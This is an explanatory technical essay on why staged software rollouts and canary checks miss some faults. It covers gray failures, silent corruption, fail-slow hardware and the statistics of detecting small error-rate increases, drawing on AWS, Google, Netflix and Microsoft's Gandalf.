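# Gray failures, silent corruption and behavioral regressions that evade canary detection

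## How a staged rollout decides that a release is healthy

Software that passed every test can still fail when real users reach it, so many companies that run large online services release new versions in stages. A staged rollout puts the new version on a small share of machines, users or requests, checks how that share is doing, and moves on to the rest only if the measurements look good. Engineers call the first share the canary, after the birds that miners took underground because bad air overcame the birds first.

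A staged rollout stops many bad releases but misses some kinds of fault. Users may experience failures that the operator's monitors do not detect. A bug may have no effect until weeks after the check ends. A processor may compute a wrong answer without raising an error, and an AI model may start giving worse answers while its usage holds steady or rises.

An online shop that changes its code for calculating delivery charges might use a release pipeline like the one Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, described in a June 2020 article, which AWS (2021) attached to a submission to the US standards agency NIST. After a colleague reviews the change, the remaining steps need no human action. Automated tests run the new code alone, with simulated replies from the other services it calls. The pipeline then installs it in a series of test environments, where further tests call real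 services the way a customer would. In the last of these, the new code runs on a single machine for half an hour or an hour, alongside machines that still have the old version. Running both versions together can expose faults that neither would show alone, such as new code that saves orders in a format the old code cannot read.

The change also reaches its first real customers on one machine, which handles at most a tenth of the requests in its area. The pipeline then waits for at least an hour. This wait is called the bake time, and it sets how long a change must run at one stage before the next begins. If no alarm goes off, the pipeline replaces the old code on the other machines nearby, typically no more than a third of them at once, and then releases the change in waves across AWS's Regions, which are geographical groups of data centres. The first wave goes to a Region with little traffic,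 so that a failure affects few people. The second goes to a busy one, where customers are likely to use all the new code. After that the sample pipeline takes three Regions together, then up to twelve. Bake times shrink as confidence grows, from at least twelve hours after the first wave to between two and four after each later one. A team can also require a minimum amount of use, for example 100 requests to a particular function. The whole process takes four or five business days.

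At each stage, a health gate lets the rollout continue only while chosen signals stay within limits. At AWS, if the failure rate, the response time or any of several other measurements crosses its threshold, the system pages an engineer and rolls back the release, reinstalling the previous version, often before the engineer has begun to look. That version is called the "last known good", which means only that it ran earlier without setting off an alarm. Rolling back also requires judgment, because a single release can bundle many separate changes and, as mcfunley points out in *You Can't Have a Rollback Button*, somebody has to decide whether each of them is reversible.

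Staging a release guards against something close to what the sociologist Charles Perrow called tight coupling. His *Accidents, Normal* describes tightly coupled systems as ones in which processes cannot wait and there is little slack, so one failure cascades into others. A change that reaches every machine at once exposes them all to the same mistake. In a staged rollout, bake time restores the delay, and the machines still on the old version provide the slack.

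The argument applies to any change, not just a new program. AWS sends configuration values through the same kind of pipeline as code. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, staged its software releases but sent configuration changes worldwide almost instantly. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company began work on staging those too after two outages in late 2025.

### What the gate measures, and against what

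AWS's sample alarm for one service covers failed requests, latency (how long replies take, both typically and for the slowest requests), processor, memory and disk use, errors in the logs, and failed health checks. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's workbook on running reliable services, recommends response codes and latency for its example of a simple web service, because users notice problems with both. It advises against using processor use as a signal, because an increase may not affect users, and engineers learn to ignore a check that often blocks releases needlessly. It recommends tracking no more than about a dozen signals.

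In *Canary Analysis Service*, Davidovič and Beyer (2018) describe the system that at the time judged hundreds of thousands of production changes a day at Google. They similarly learned from experience that good health metrics are surprisingly rare. A good metric stays stable while the service is well and moves sharply when it is not. Most of what a service records is useful only for tracking down some narrow problem.

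Operators can add business measures such as completed orders or new subscriptions. The sample alarms in AWS's account include no such measures. The closest thing it describes is an automatic rollback if the number of requests suddenly drops to zero, which would miss a release that charged customers the wrong amount while they kept ordering.

These numbers mean little on their own. An error rate of 0.8% on a Monday morning may be normal or a sign of a serious failure. Operators therefore compare the canary with a control group of similar machines or users that stay on the old version over the same period. Google's chapter warns against updating everything and comparing the service before and after, because traffic changes over time regardless of the software. For a Monday release, that would mean comparing a working day with a weekend.

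A control group also helps with a piece of arithmetic. In Google's example the new version fails 20% of requests and the canary receives 5% of the traffic. Across the whole service that makes

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01,

an overall error rate of 1%, which may look like background noise. The small figure is what customers gain from the canary, and it is also what makes the fault hard to see. Split the same data by version and the canary shows 20% beside a control group with almost no errors. AWS handles this by giving the one-machine stage alarms of its own, which count only the requests that machine served.

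The rollout tool sends Google's analysis service a list of canary machines, a list of control machines and the time window to compare. For each check, the service fetches the same measurement from both groups and applies a statistical test, or a rule of thumb that imitates how a person would compare two graphs. Each check passes or fails, and a single failure normally fails the release. In practice, the service needs at least five minutes of data. It tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, and Davidovič and Beyer are explicit that it does not try to establish absolute health. If the two groups share a database or a network, a bad canary can slow the control group too, so the difference between them stays small and the comparison can miss the problem. The chapter's remedy is to keep some absolute limits alongside the comparison.

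It is hard to establish how many outages these checks prevent. Davidovič and Beyer write that the service has likely prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a formal review, and that groups at Google that do not use it have noticeably more of them, though careful teams may simply be more likely to adopt it. The developers considered an experiment in which the service would pass some releases that had failed, but dropped the idea because the size of an outage depends on too many other things. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report an estimate from the navigation app Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents. Some of the remaining incidents will have had nothing to do with a release, and others presumably began with a change that looked healthy.

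### Five conditions

A canary stops a fault only if all of these hold:

1. The fault is present in the canary group.
2. It activates within the bake time.
3. It changes a signal that the operator measures.
4. The change stands out from noise.
5. The operator attributes the change to the release, and acts.

The canary stops a fault only if all five conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones above it, the canary would stop 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of faults. The 90% is illustrative, and real values depend heavily on the kind of fault. More importantly, for some kinds one of the five probabilities is close to zero, so improving the other four barely helps.

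**Presence.** Suppose the shop's new code fails on addresses without a postcode, and the canary machines serve only Germany, where every address has one. The failure never occurs in the canary, so it can't be detected there. Google's chapter calls for a canary large and busy enough to represent the whole service, and adds that time of day matters because performance faults typically appear only under heavy load. These requirements conflict with the aim of limiting harm. AWS's quiet first Region reduces the harm a fault can do, but also makes the fault less likely to appear.

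A fault can also surface outside the machines that received the change. In Microsoft's example, a service changes its interface and breaks another service downstream. To catch such faults, AWS's pipeline watches the alarms of the same team's other services, and Google's can compare the back-end machines that receive requests from the canary with those that receive them from the old version. Neither check catches an effect that appears only when most of the fleet is running the new code. Brooker (2022) notes that a new component can change the behavior of an entire system, and a canary of one machine may be too small to trigger such a change.

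A canary can catch a fault only if the fault becomes active during the rollout. Suppose the mistake is in the shop's Christmas surcharge, which applies from 1 December. If the release starts on 10 November, the new code is running everywhere a week later with a clean record. AWS uses bake time to catch faults it calls "slow burning", but its longest standard wait is measured in hours. A fault that takes three days to appear will probably trip an alarm first in the Region that received the change first, but by then other Regions will have the change too. Longer waits also slow releases. Google's chapter strongly advises running one canary at a time, and a team that does this while releasing twenty times a day has at most 72 minutes for each canary.

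A release that mistakenly charges nothing for parcels over 30 kilograms can still load pages quickly, return a success code for every request and increase orders. The usual signals are good at recording crashes, error codes and missing replies. A gate built on them relies on what engineers call the fail-stop assumption, that a component either works correctly or visibly stops. Code that keeps running but returns a wrong answer violates this assumption, and the gate counts the answer as a success.

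Google's chapter lists correctness among the things one could measure in its example service, but settles on response codes and latency as the best choices. Correctness is harder to monitor because checking a delivery charge requires knowing the right amount, while error codes can simply be counted. Other failures are visible, but only from the customer's side, a condition researchers call differential observability.

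Random variation can hide a small increase in failures. Suppose the old version fails on 5 orders in every 1,000 and the new one on 6. After 2,000 orders, the canary should have about 12 failures, compared with about 10 for the old version. But the old version's count would often vary between 4 and 16 by chance, so 12 failures isn't enough to show that the new version is worse. Over ten million orders, the same defect would spoil 10,000 more orders. Tighter limits would catch more such faults but also stop more good releases, and Google's chapter describes setting limits as laborious work that can produce badly misleading results if done carelessly. Google's analysis service does this work for users by learning each system's normal behavior from past rollouts, but it uses the most generous setting for a new check with no history.

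The engineer Lorin Hochstein argues that a gradual rollout can obscure a problem, according to SRE Weekly's *Issue #496*. This could happen, for instance, when a version reaches another 1% of users each day, because errors would rise gradually while people looking for trouble watch for a sudden jump.

**Attribution and action.** Suppose a faulty release raises the canary's error rate while the shop's payment provider is also having problems. The engineer on duty blames the provider, overrides the gate and ships the fault to everyone. Davidovič and Beyer report similar incidents at Google, in which users disregarded a failed canary and pushed a broken release, and they attribute many of these to mistrust of complex automation. Their system also learns from past rollouts which failures to expect and ignores them, so that it can adapt to unusual but intended changes. A user who keeps retrying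 a dangerous release therefore trains the system to accept it.

Microsoft built a monitor called Gandalf largely to link problems anywhere in its cloud to the rollouts that caused them. For rollouts of the software that manages the cloud, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) report in *Gandalf* a precision of 94.9% and a recall of 99.8%. Roughly one alarm in twenty was false, and the monitor missed about one bad rollout in 500. These are very good figures for faults that leave a trace in the data. But recall can count only the bad rollouts that somebody eventually recognised, so it would leave out a release whose damage nobody ever traced.

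## What a canary can detect statistically

Suppose a canary receives 10,000 requests an hour, and the new version has a bug that makes 1 request in 10,000 fail. Each request fails with probability p = 0.0001 and escapes with probability 1 − p. If the requests are independent, all n of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

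The bug therefore has a 63% chance of causing a failure within the first hour, a 95% chance within three hours, and a 99% chance within a little over four and a half hours.

The same formula works backwards. If the first hour passes without a failure, any bug is probably rare, and the formula gives a limit on how common it could still be. A 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

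p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a canary serves n requests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 requests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the canary received those requests in one hour while handling 1% of the traffic, the whole service receives a million requests an hour and could have as many as 300 failures an hour once the release is complete.

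Both results assume that requests are independent, which is optimistic. A customer whose order fails usually tries again, so 10,000 requests from 200 customers provide much less information than 10,000 requests from 10,000 customers. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes streaming canary tests in which the experimental unit is the device, not the request.

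### Telling a fault from the background

A single failure reveals a bug only if the old version never fails in that way. Most services always have some errors, such as those from dropped connections or expired cards. If the old version already fails on 0.1% of requests, the same bug raises the rate to 0.11%. The canary then has about 11 failures an hour instead of 10, but chance alone typically moves the count by about three in either direction.

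The number of requests that each group needs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that one harmless release in twenty shows a "significant" difference by chance. The 0.84 sets the statistical power at 80%, the probability that the test detects the difference when it is real. For 0.1% against 0.11%, n comes to about 1.65 million requests per group. At 10,000 an hour that takes 165 hours, or nearly seven days.

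| Error rate of the new version (old version: 0.1%) | Requests per group | Time at 10,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | 1,650,000 | 165 hours |
| 0.15% | 78,000 | 8 hours |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 1% | 1,060 | 6 minutes |

The formula squares the difference between the rates, so a fault half as large takes roughly four times as long to detect. In one hour, the smallest rise this canary can reliably detect is from 0.1% to about 0.27%. It would flag the rise to 0.11% only about 4% of the time and a harmless release 2.5% of the time, so the test is close to useless for a fault of this size.

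A better design reduces the required sample size somewhat. Testing only for deterioration lowers it from 1.65 million to about 1.3 million. Comparing the canary with the entire rest of the service, instead of with a control group of equal size, can at best roughly halve it, because the canary's own random variation remains.

### Faults that start late or hit few users

Only requests that arrive after a fault becomes active count towards n. If the canary runs for twelve hours and the fault starts after ten, n is 20,000 and the chance of at least one failure is 86%. If the fault starts after thirteen hours, n is zero, however much traffic the canary receives. Li and colleagues describe a fault in Microsoft's Azure cloud that surfaced more than 32 hours after an update and hit a few machines at a time, without any obvious spike. They also report that most catastrophic problems at Azure appear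 within an hour of the rollout, so even a short canary is useful for catching the faults that would do the most damage in the least time.

Averages cause a different difficulty. An increase of 0.01 percentage points can mean that one request in 10,000 fails at random, and the customer tries again and succeeds. It can also mean that one old television model, which sends one request in 10,000, can no longer play anything. In general, the average rises by the segment's share of the traffic multiplied by the additional failure rate within it:

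0.0001 × 1.00 = 0.0001.

Both faults have the same effect on the average, so detecting either one from the average takes 165 hours. The canary receives about one request an hour from the old television model, and all of them fail. With a background error rate of 0.1%, two independent requests would both fail by chance one time in a million. An operator who thought to split the data by television model might therefore detect this fault in a couple of hours, provided the requests come from different households.

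The p in these formulas is the failure rate in the canary's own traffic. If the old televisions are ten times rarer in the canary than among all users, the chance of seeing a failure within the first hour drops from 63% to less than 10%. If the canary has none, the chance is zero, and the rule of three gives a reassuring bound that applies only to other devices. Azure had this problem with an update to a service that manages virtual disks. The update passed every earlier stage, then exposed a compatibility bug in a single French region late in the rollout. Li and colleagues report that the bug affected only three customer subscriptions because monitoring continued to the end of the rollout.

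The canary machines may also be unusual. Google points out that some machines have a different kernel, run too many other programs or sit on a congested part of the network, and that such differences affect the comparison as much as the release does. Using more machines reduces this error, but sending more requests to the same machines doesn't remove it.

### Too many checks and too many looks

An operator who worries about missing a fault will be tempted to watch more signals and to look at them more often. Both habits increase the opposite error, a false alarm on a harmless release. If a gate runs twelve independent checks at a 5% significance level and blocks the release when any one of them fails, it blocks

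1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46,

or 46%, of harmless releases. Google's analysis service applies such a rule to failures that it does not expect. To keep the total at 5%, each check would have to use a level of about 0.4%. The rise from 0.1% to 0.11% would then take 2.9 million requests per group, or twelve days.

Kayenta, a canary analysis tool that Google and Netflix released in 2018, combines the metrics into a score instead. Kaul and Phillips's *Introducing Kayenta* describes sending a small share of traffic, such as 1%, to the new version and to a freshly started copy of the old one, called the baseline. Each typically gets three instances, and the production machines stay as they were. The baseline is freshly started because a program that has just started behaves differently from one that has run for weeks. However, the baseline is only as large as the canary, and a larger control group could have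 nearly halved the number of requests needed.

Kayenta compares the canary with the baseline one metric at a time. *How canary judgment works*, from the documentation of Spinnaker, the release system that Kayenta plugs into, describes the default method as a Mann-Whitney U test. The test compares how the canary's and the baseline's values rank against each other, and it does not assume that they follow a bell curve. Kayenta flags a metric only if the 98% confidence interval for the difference lies outside a tolerance band around zero. The band extends a quarter of the estimated difference to either side, so if the canary seems 40 milliseconds slower, the whole interval must be above 10 milliseconds. The change must also exceed a limit the team chose, in the direction the team considers bad.

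These conditions filter out noise, but they also let some real deterioration through. In one of Spinnaker's worked examples, latency rises by 23%, above the team's 20% limit, yet the canary passes because the measurements vary so much that the interval overlaps the band.

Kayenta then scores the release from 0 to 100 by the percentage of metrics that passed, weighted by metric group. A high score continues the rollout, a low one ends it, and a team can have a person decide the cases in between. With ten equally weighted metrics and a pass mark of 90, a release can clearly worsen one metric and still pass, so a serious fault can go unnoticed in the score, as it can in the average error rate. Teams can prevent this by marking a metric as critical, which sets the whole score to zero if that metric worsens enough.

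Missing data can also hide errors. For error counts, Spinnaker recommends a setting that replaces missing values with zeros, because no data often means no errors. But a new version that fails to report its errors would also produce zeros, so it would pass.

### Testing continuously

A Mann-Whitney test has its stated false-alarm rate only if the operator runs it once, at a time fixed in advance. At Netflix, developers ran Kayenta's tests repeatedly during a canary, hoping to catch problems early. Each additional run raises the probability of finding a "significant" difference by chance.

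Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, used simulated canaries to measure how often repeated testing raises false alarms. They drew the values for both versions from the same distribution, so every alarm was false, and tested at the 5% level after every new pair of values, up to 5,000 pairs. The Mann-Whitney test raised a false alarm in 57 of 100 runs, and another standard test, Kolmogorov-Smirnov, in 64. Their own sequential method raised none. Its guaranteed limit on false alarms holds however long the test runs, so it is conservative over a limited period.

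The method estimates, for each version, what share of the measurements lies at or below every possible value, and draws a band of uncertainty around that curve. For a single look after n measurements, with a false-alarm rate α, the half-width of the band is

√(ln(2/α) / 2n).

For continuous monitoring, Lindon and colleagues use a wider band, derived by the statisticians Steven Howard and Aaditya Ramdas:

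0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n).

The probability that the true curve ever leaves this band, at any n, is at most α. After 10,000 measurements with α = 0.05, the half-widths are about 0.014 for a single look and 0.028 for continuous monitoring. Shrinking the wider half-width to 0.014 would take about 42,000 measurements, so continuous monitoring needs roughly four times as much data for the same precision. In return, the operator can stop a badly broken release as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

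The test stops with an alarm when the bands for the two versions no longer overlap and the new version is worse. It stops with a pass when the largest plausible difference falls below a tolerance set by the developer. Without this second rule, the test of a healthy release would usually never end. A developer who sets the tolerance at one percentage point is also choosing to accept faults that cause a smaller difference.

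Comparing whole distributions also detects faults that don't change the mean. Netflix measures the delay between a viewer pressing play and the video starting. A release could make this delay slightly shorter for most viewers and much longer for those with slow connections, without changing the mean. Lindon and colleagues argue that the slow cases matter most, because these viewers are already the most likely to cancel.

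In one real canary, their test detected an increase in this delay after about 65 seconds, when the median had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug prevented playback on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. The older approach would have taken at least half an hour in both cases. The method's developers chose these two examples, and both involve events that arrive in large numbers within seconds, so they don't establish how often the method misses a fault.

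Lindon and colleagues acknowledge that rarely used devices need longer tests. For counts of events, their method also assumes that the usual gap between events stays constant, but over a long test the gap changes because people watch more in the evening. Lindon and Malek developed tests that tolerate such changes by tracking which version each error came from. If both versions receive equal traffic and work equally well, each new error is equally likely to come from either version at any time of day.

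Other work has tried to shorten the wait or monitor more kinds of signals. Regression adjustment removes variation that other information about a device can predict, and *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* reports that it clearly shortened a streaming canary. In 2025, *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes* presented a method for continuously monitoring crashes and customer support calls. Support calls can reveal faults that the service does not record.

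Companies use different methods. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* explains why the company uses group sequential tests, which divide the permitted false-alarm rate among a series of looks at the data. It recommends choosing a test based on whether data arrives in batches or continuously and whether the operator can estimate the maximum sample size beforehand. Some of the recent interest comes from AI-written code. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, report that the food-business company CloudKitchens puts more than 80% of its service releases through a canary. They have not yet seen code quality fall, but want a defence in case it does.

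None of these methods makes a tiny effect easy to detect. Even an efficient test needs hundreds of thousands of requests to distinguish a rate of 0.11% from one of 0.1%.

### Gandalf and the problem of attribution

A longer observation period makes it harder to tell which release caused a failure, because other releases happen in the meantime. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day when Li and colleagues described Gandalf, and about 45% of its clusters received several on the same day. If a machine crashes two days after an update, half a dozen later updates may be equally plausible causes.

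Gandalf runs two analyses in parallel. The fast one repeats every five minutes and covers faults within an hour before and after each update on each machine. The slow one repeats every hour, covers 30 days, and can stop a rollout that the fast one has already approved.

Gandalf first groups error messages with similar text, since one generic error code can cover several unrelated faults and hide an increase in any of them. For each group, it uses the previous 30 days to forecast the normal number of errors, and marks an anomaly when the actual number differs from the forecast by more than four standard deviations. This strict threshold suits a system that tracks more than 2,000 types of fault.

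To find the responsible rollout, Gandalf compares faults before and after each update on the same machine. A fault counts as a vote for every component that received an update shortly before it, and as a veto for every component that received one shortly after. If Pᵢ is the number of votes in a given period after the update and B the number of vetoes from the 72 hours before it, the score for a component is

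S = Σ wᵢ × log((Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1)).

The periods are one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and all the time since the update, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Suppose 50 machines show a fault within an hour of an update. If 4 showed it in the three days before the update, the fraction is 47/5 and the score is high. If 40 did, the fraction is 11/41, so its logarithm is negative and the update is an unlikely cause.

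Gandalf also checks whether the affected machines received the suspected update. In Microsoft's evaluation, it ruled out an update if fewer than 80% of them had. Li and colleagues report that this check raised precision, the share of alarms that are correct, by 77%. Gandalf also gradually reduces the scores of old rollouts, and a classifier trained on past cases then decides whether the damage is large enough to stop the release.

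The method worked on faults that an ordinary canary would have missed. An update to Azure's network software caused crashes between 24 and 72 hours after installation, because an upgrade script had overlooked one hardware revision. Gandalf traced the crashes to the right update although many others were under way. In another case, a new version of the service that manages virtual machines caused failures in a different component. The team responsible for the service was sure that its release had not caused the failures and overrode the alarm. After Gandalf raised the alarm again at the next stage, the team investigated and found the bug.

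Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in rollouts to the machines that host customers' software, with a precision of 92.4%. Li and colleagues also report 100% recall for these rollouts, but this means that no bad rollout caused an outage in Azure's most serious categories, so smaller faults could have gone undetected without lowering the figure.

For the software that manages the cloud, the 99.8% recall also overstates the share of bad rollouts that Gandalf caught. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, of which 2 were false, and missed 2 real problems. Recall normally means the share of real problems caught, which would be 37 out of 39, or about 95%. The published figure matches 2 misses among the roughly 1,200 deployments that Gandalf examined, most of which had nothing wrong with them. The 95% is also a rough estimate, because it is based on only 39 known problems.

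Incomplete logs caused one of the two misses. In the other, the faulty component reported generic timeouts instead of a specific error. Gandalf also depends on engineers to identify which signals matter. In a test on rollouts from early 2019, recall fell by 73.2% when Microsoft removed the weights that engineers had assigned to new fault types.

Even when a fault leaves plenty of evidence, it can be attributed to the wrong release. One update accidentally deleted a folder on Azure machines, but nothing failed until a customer's later operating system update tried to use the folder. Gandalf attributed the failures to the customer's update. Gandalf also has to discount a constant background of faults unrelated to any rollout. Li and colleagues include gray failures in that background, which are faults that at least one user of a system can see while the system's own monitor reports it healthy.

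## Gray failures that users see and monitors do not

A virtual machine can lose its network connection while the cloud that runs it still records it as healthy. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes incidents of this kind at Azure. A compute manager identifies virtual machines that need repair by their heartbeats, short messages sent at regular intervals to show that a machine is running. Each virtual machine passes its heartbeats to an agent on the physical computer that hosts it, and the agent forwards them over its own connection. If a faulty driver cuts off the virtual machine's network, customers can't reach the programs on it, but the heartbeats keep arriving because they don't use that network.

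In one incident, network traffic inside a virtual machine dropped shortly after Azure moved it to another host. The compute manager recorded the machine as down only when its user rebooted it, and Azure found the underlying problem much later.

Huang and colleagues draw a general model from such cases. An app is any program, person or other system that uses the system's service, so a storage service is an app of the network that carries its data. An observer inside the system collects information about its health, and a reactor responds to that information, for example by restarting a machine or rerouting traffic. A gray failure occurs when the system appears unhealthy to at least one app but healthy to the observer. The reactor then gets no signal to act, and repair often starts only after somebody complains.

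| | Observer finds the system healthy | Observer finds the system unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| **App finds it healthy** | Working system, or a hidden fault too small to matter yet | Early warning and a chance to repair, or a false alarm |
| **App finds it unhealthy** | Gray failure | Crash or other visible failure, and repair begins |

Differential observability covers both cases in which a system's observer and the apps using the system disagree about whether it is healthy. It is useful when the observer finds a fault before it affects any app, and harmful when the fault affects an app first.

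The definition depends on what each side notices, not on whether anything is broken. A customer's program that fails because of its own bug counts as a gray failure if the customer blames Azure. If the online shop charges the wrong delivery fee and neither the buyer nor the monitor notices, the case belongs in the top left cell with the working systems.

An observer can also measure the right thing and still miss the fault. In an example from AWS's *Gray failures*, three applications use one service, with average latencies of 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds, and the service reacts only if the overall average passes 60. When the first application's latency rises to 70, the overall average becomes

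(70 + 53 + 56) / 3 ≈ 59.7,

and nothing happens. The first application now waits 40% longer, which may be enough to make its requests time out. In 2025 a routing fault at Anthropic likewise affected only some of the requests to its Claude models.

AWS also describes a network fault between two Availability Zones, which are separate sites within a Region. Some database connections from the first zone fail. The machines in that zone still pass their own checks, the load balancer treats them as available, and the database service's checks show that its database is healthy. These checks are accurate for the individual components, but none tests the connection between the zones.

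### From a hidden fault to a collapse

A gray failure often begins as a fault too small to affect anyone. A typical example is a memory leak, in which a program keeps allocating memory without releasing it. At first the machine has plenty to spare. As memory runs short, requests slow down or fail, and users notice while the heartbeat continues. Eventually the program crashes, and the observer detects the failure too. An intermittent fault can move between these states many times.

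A leak of this kind caused a large AWS outage in October 2012. AWS was monitoring memory use, but no alarm went off, because AWS had found it hard to set an accurate threshold for a system that changed so much (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018, *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection*).

At Azure, automatic repair turned one gray failure into a collapse. A storage manager chose which servers should hold new data. One server was badly short of capacity, but a bug in resource reporting hid this from the manager, which kept sending data there. The server crashed, rebooted and looked healthy, so the manager sent it more data and it crashed again. After several rounds, a failure detector classed the server as beyond repair and took it out of service.

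The machine was overfull rather than broken, and removing it left less room for everyone else's data. A flaw in how Azure copied data between servers reduced the space further. As the remaining servers ran short of space, more of them went through the same cycle, and the failure cascaded. The virtual machines that used this storage had recorded more failed disk operations before the storage service detected anything. Huang and colleagues argue that Azure could have used this interval to prevent the cascade.

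Teams can also agree that something is broken but disagree about what. An Azure virtual machine runs in one cluster and accesses its virtual disk in another over the network. A storage or network fault can therefore crash the virtual machine, and if no detector catches the original fault, the compute cluster's detector may attribute the crash to the compute software. Azure's teams blamed one another in such cases because nobody had clear evidence. Engineers traced many of these failures by collecting disk errors from across the cloud and mapping them onto the cluster and network layout. For example, if all the affected machines sit behind one switch, that switch is the likely cause.

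### When redundancy hurts

Data centres connect their servers through several core switches so that if one stops, the network can send traffic through the others. But if a switch keeps running while silently dropping some packets, the network keeps using it.

How much harm this does depends on how many servers each user's request involves. A front-end server often sends requests to m back-end servers and waits for almost all of them to reply. Suppose that each of these requests passes through one of n core switches at random. It avoids a particular switch with probability (n − 1)/n, and if the choices are independent, all m avoid it with probability ((n − 1)/n)ᵐ. The probability that at least one crosses it is

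1 − ((n − 1)/n)ᵐ.

With n = 4 switches and m = 20 back-end servers, a request to one server has a 25% chance of crossing the bad switch, while a request that involves all 20 has a 1 − 0.75²⁰ ≈ 99.7% chance.

Extra switches don't help much when each request involves many back-end servers, and each of them can fail. If every switch has a 1% chance of being faulty at a given moment, the chance that at least one is faulty rises from about 4% with four switches to about 15% with sixteen. A request that involves 100 back-end servers is almost certain to cross any given switch in either network. The larger network would therefore slow nearly all its users about 15% of the time, compared with about 4% for the smaller one.

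Huang and colleagues conclude that a gray failure at any core switch delays nearly every request. That holds if the faulty switch delays most of the traffic passing through it. But suppose four core switches share traffic equally, one drops 1% of its packets, and each of the 20 back-end requests is a single packet. The chance that a user's request loses at least one packet is then 1 − (1 − 0.01/4)²⁰, or about 5%. When the fault is this mild, adding switches makes little difference, because each one adds a possible fault but also reduces the traffic through the others.

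### How often software and hardware fail this way

Huang and colleagues write, from their experience at Azure, that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but they give no count. Later studies have counted related faults.

A partial failure breaks some of a program's functions while the program keeps running. In *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (2020), Lou, Huang and Smith examined 100 partial failures, 20 from each of five widely used open-source systems. They sampled critical-priority bug reports and discarded complete crashes. In 48 cases some function was stuck, in 17 it was extremely slow, and in 13 a module had become a "zombie", still running but in an undefined state. Fifteen failures silently lost data, corrupted data or produced wrong results.

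Most of these failures would have been hard to find before release, because in 71 cases the bug had no effect without a particular environment, input or fault in another process. In 68 cases the program did not recover until somebody restarted or repaired it. The median diagnosis took six days and five hours, about as long as AWS's sample pipeline takes to release a change worldwide.

A canary could have caught some of these failures. After one upgrade of the Cassandra database, read latency rose from 6 milliseconds to more than 100, which an ordinary latency check would detect. A failure in a new feature of the HDFS file system would have been harder to catch. The feature let programs read local data directly, but it relied on a module that could exit by accident in production, after which those reads hung while the rest of the process kept running. The sample contains only bugs that somebody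 recognised and reported, so it can't show how common partial failures are, and it probably includes too few silent ones. *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems* (Wu, Pan and Huang, 2024) reports 20 new bugs that cause partial failures, found by injecting faults into the latest releases of six extensively tested systems.

Hardware can also keep working at a fraction of its normal speed, which engineers call a fail-slow fault. *Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) collects 101 reports of such faults from 12 institutions, covering disks, solid-state drives, memory, network equipment and processors. In one report, a network card slowed from a gigabit to a kilobit per second and held up a cluster of 100 machines. Tasks waiting for the card continued to occupy healthy machines, so new jobs could not start.

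The cause can be some distance from the slow component. When a fan stopped in one computer, the other fans sped up to compensate, and their vibration slowed the disks. At another site, an operator rocking in a chair beside a storage cluster repeatedly knocked drives out of it. External conditions such as heat, power supply and vibration made up 39% of the causes, which limits what a test can reproduce. One vendor tried for months to reproduce a fault at sea level, but the hardware slowed down only at high altitude.

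Hiding errors can also slow a system down. A device that silently retries failed operations loses little time while errors are rare, but it may spend most of its time on retries once errors become frequent.

Operators needed days to pinpoint the fault in 13% of the reports, weeks in 11% and months in 17%; the time is unknown for 45%. Engineers contributed incidents they still remembered vividly, so the collection favours severe and puzzling cases. In *Perseus*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2023) monitored 248,000 storage drives for ten months and found 304 fail-slow cases, or about one drive in 800.

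Large AI training runs are especially sensitive to slow machines, because all the machines synchronise at every step and wait for the slowest. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that operators of a cluster of 504 graphics processors could identify slow machines only by noticing that some sessions ran at different speeds from others, since nothing recorded the speed of each step. It also cites a study in which 59% of large training jobs had fail-slow machines and finished about 35% late on average. Another cited study found delays from stragglers in 42.5% of jobs, but attributed most of these delays to unevenly divided work and pauses for memory clean-up rather than to faulty machines.

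### Evidence from the requesting side

Huang and colleagues divide gray failures into extrinsic and intrinsic. An extrinsic failure is one that a better observer would catch. The broken network that the heartbeat bypasses appears to be an example, since Azure could also read the network counters inside the virtual machine. In an intrinsic failure, no single component has enough information. A server can detect that packets went missing but not which of many switches dropped them, so finding the switch requires reports from many servers.

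An operator could try to tolerate such faults without detecting them. Byzantine fault tolerance lets a group of machines agree on correct results as long as fewer than a third of them misbehave, no matter how they misbehave. But these methods cope poorly with slow machines, and in 2017 Huang and colleagues knew of no production system that used them. Undetected faulty machines also stay in place, so their number can eventually exceed the limit.

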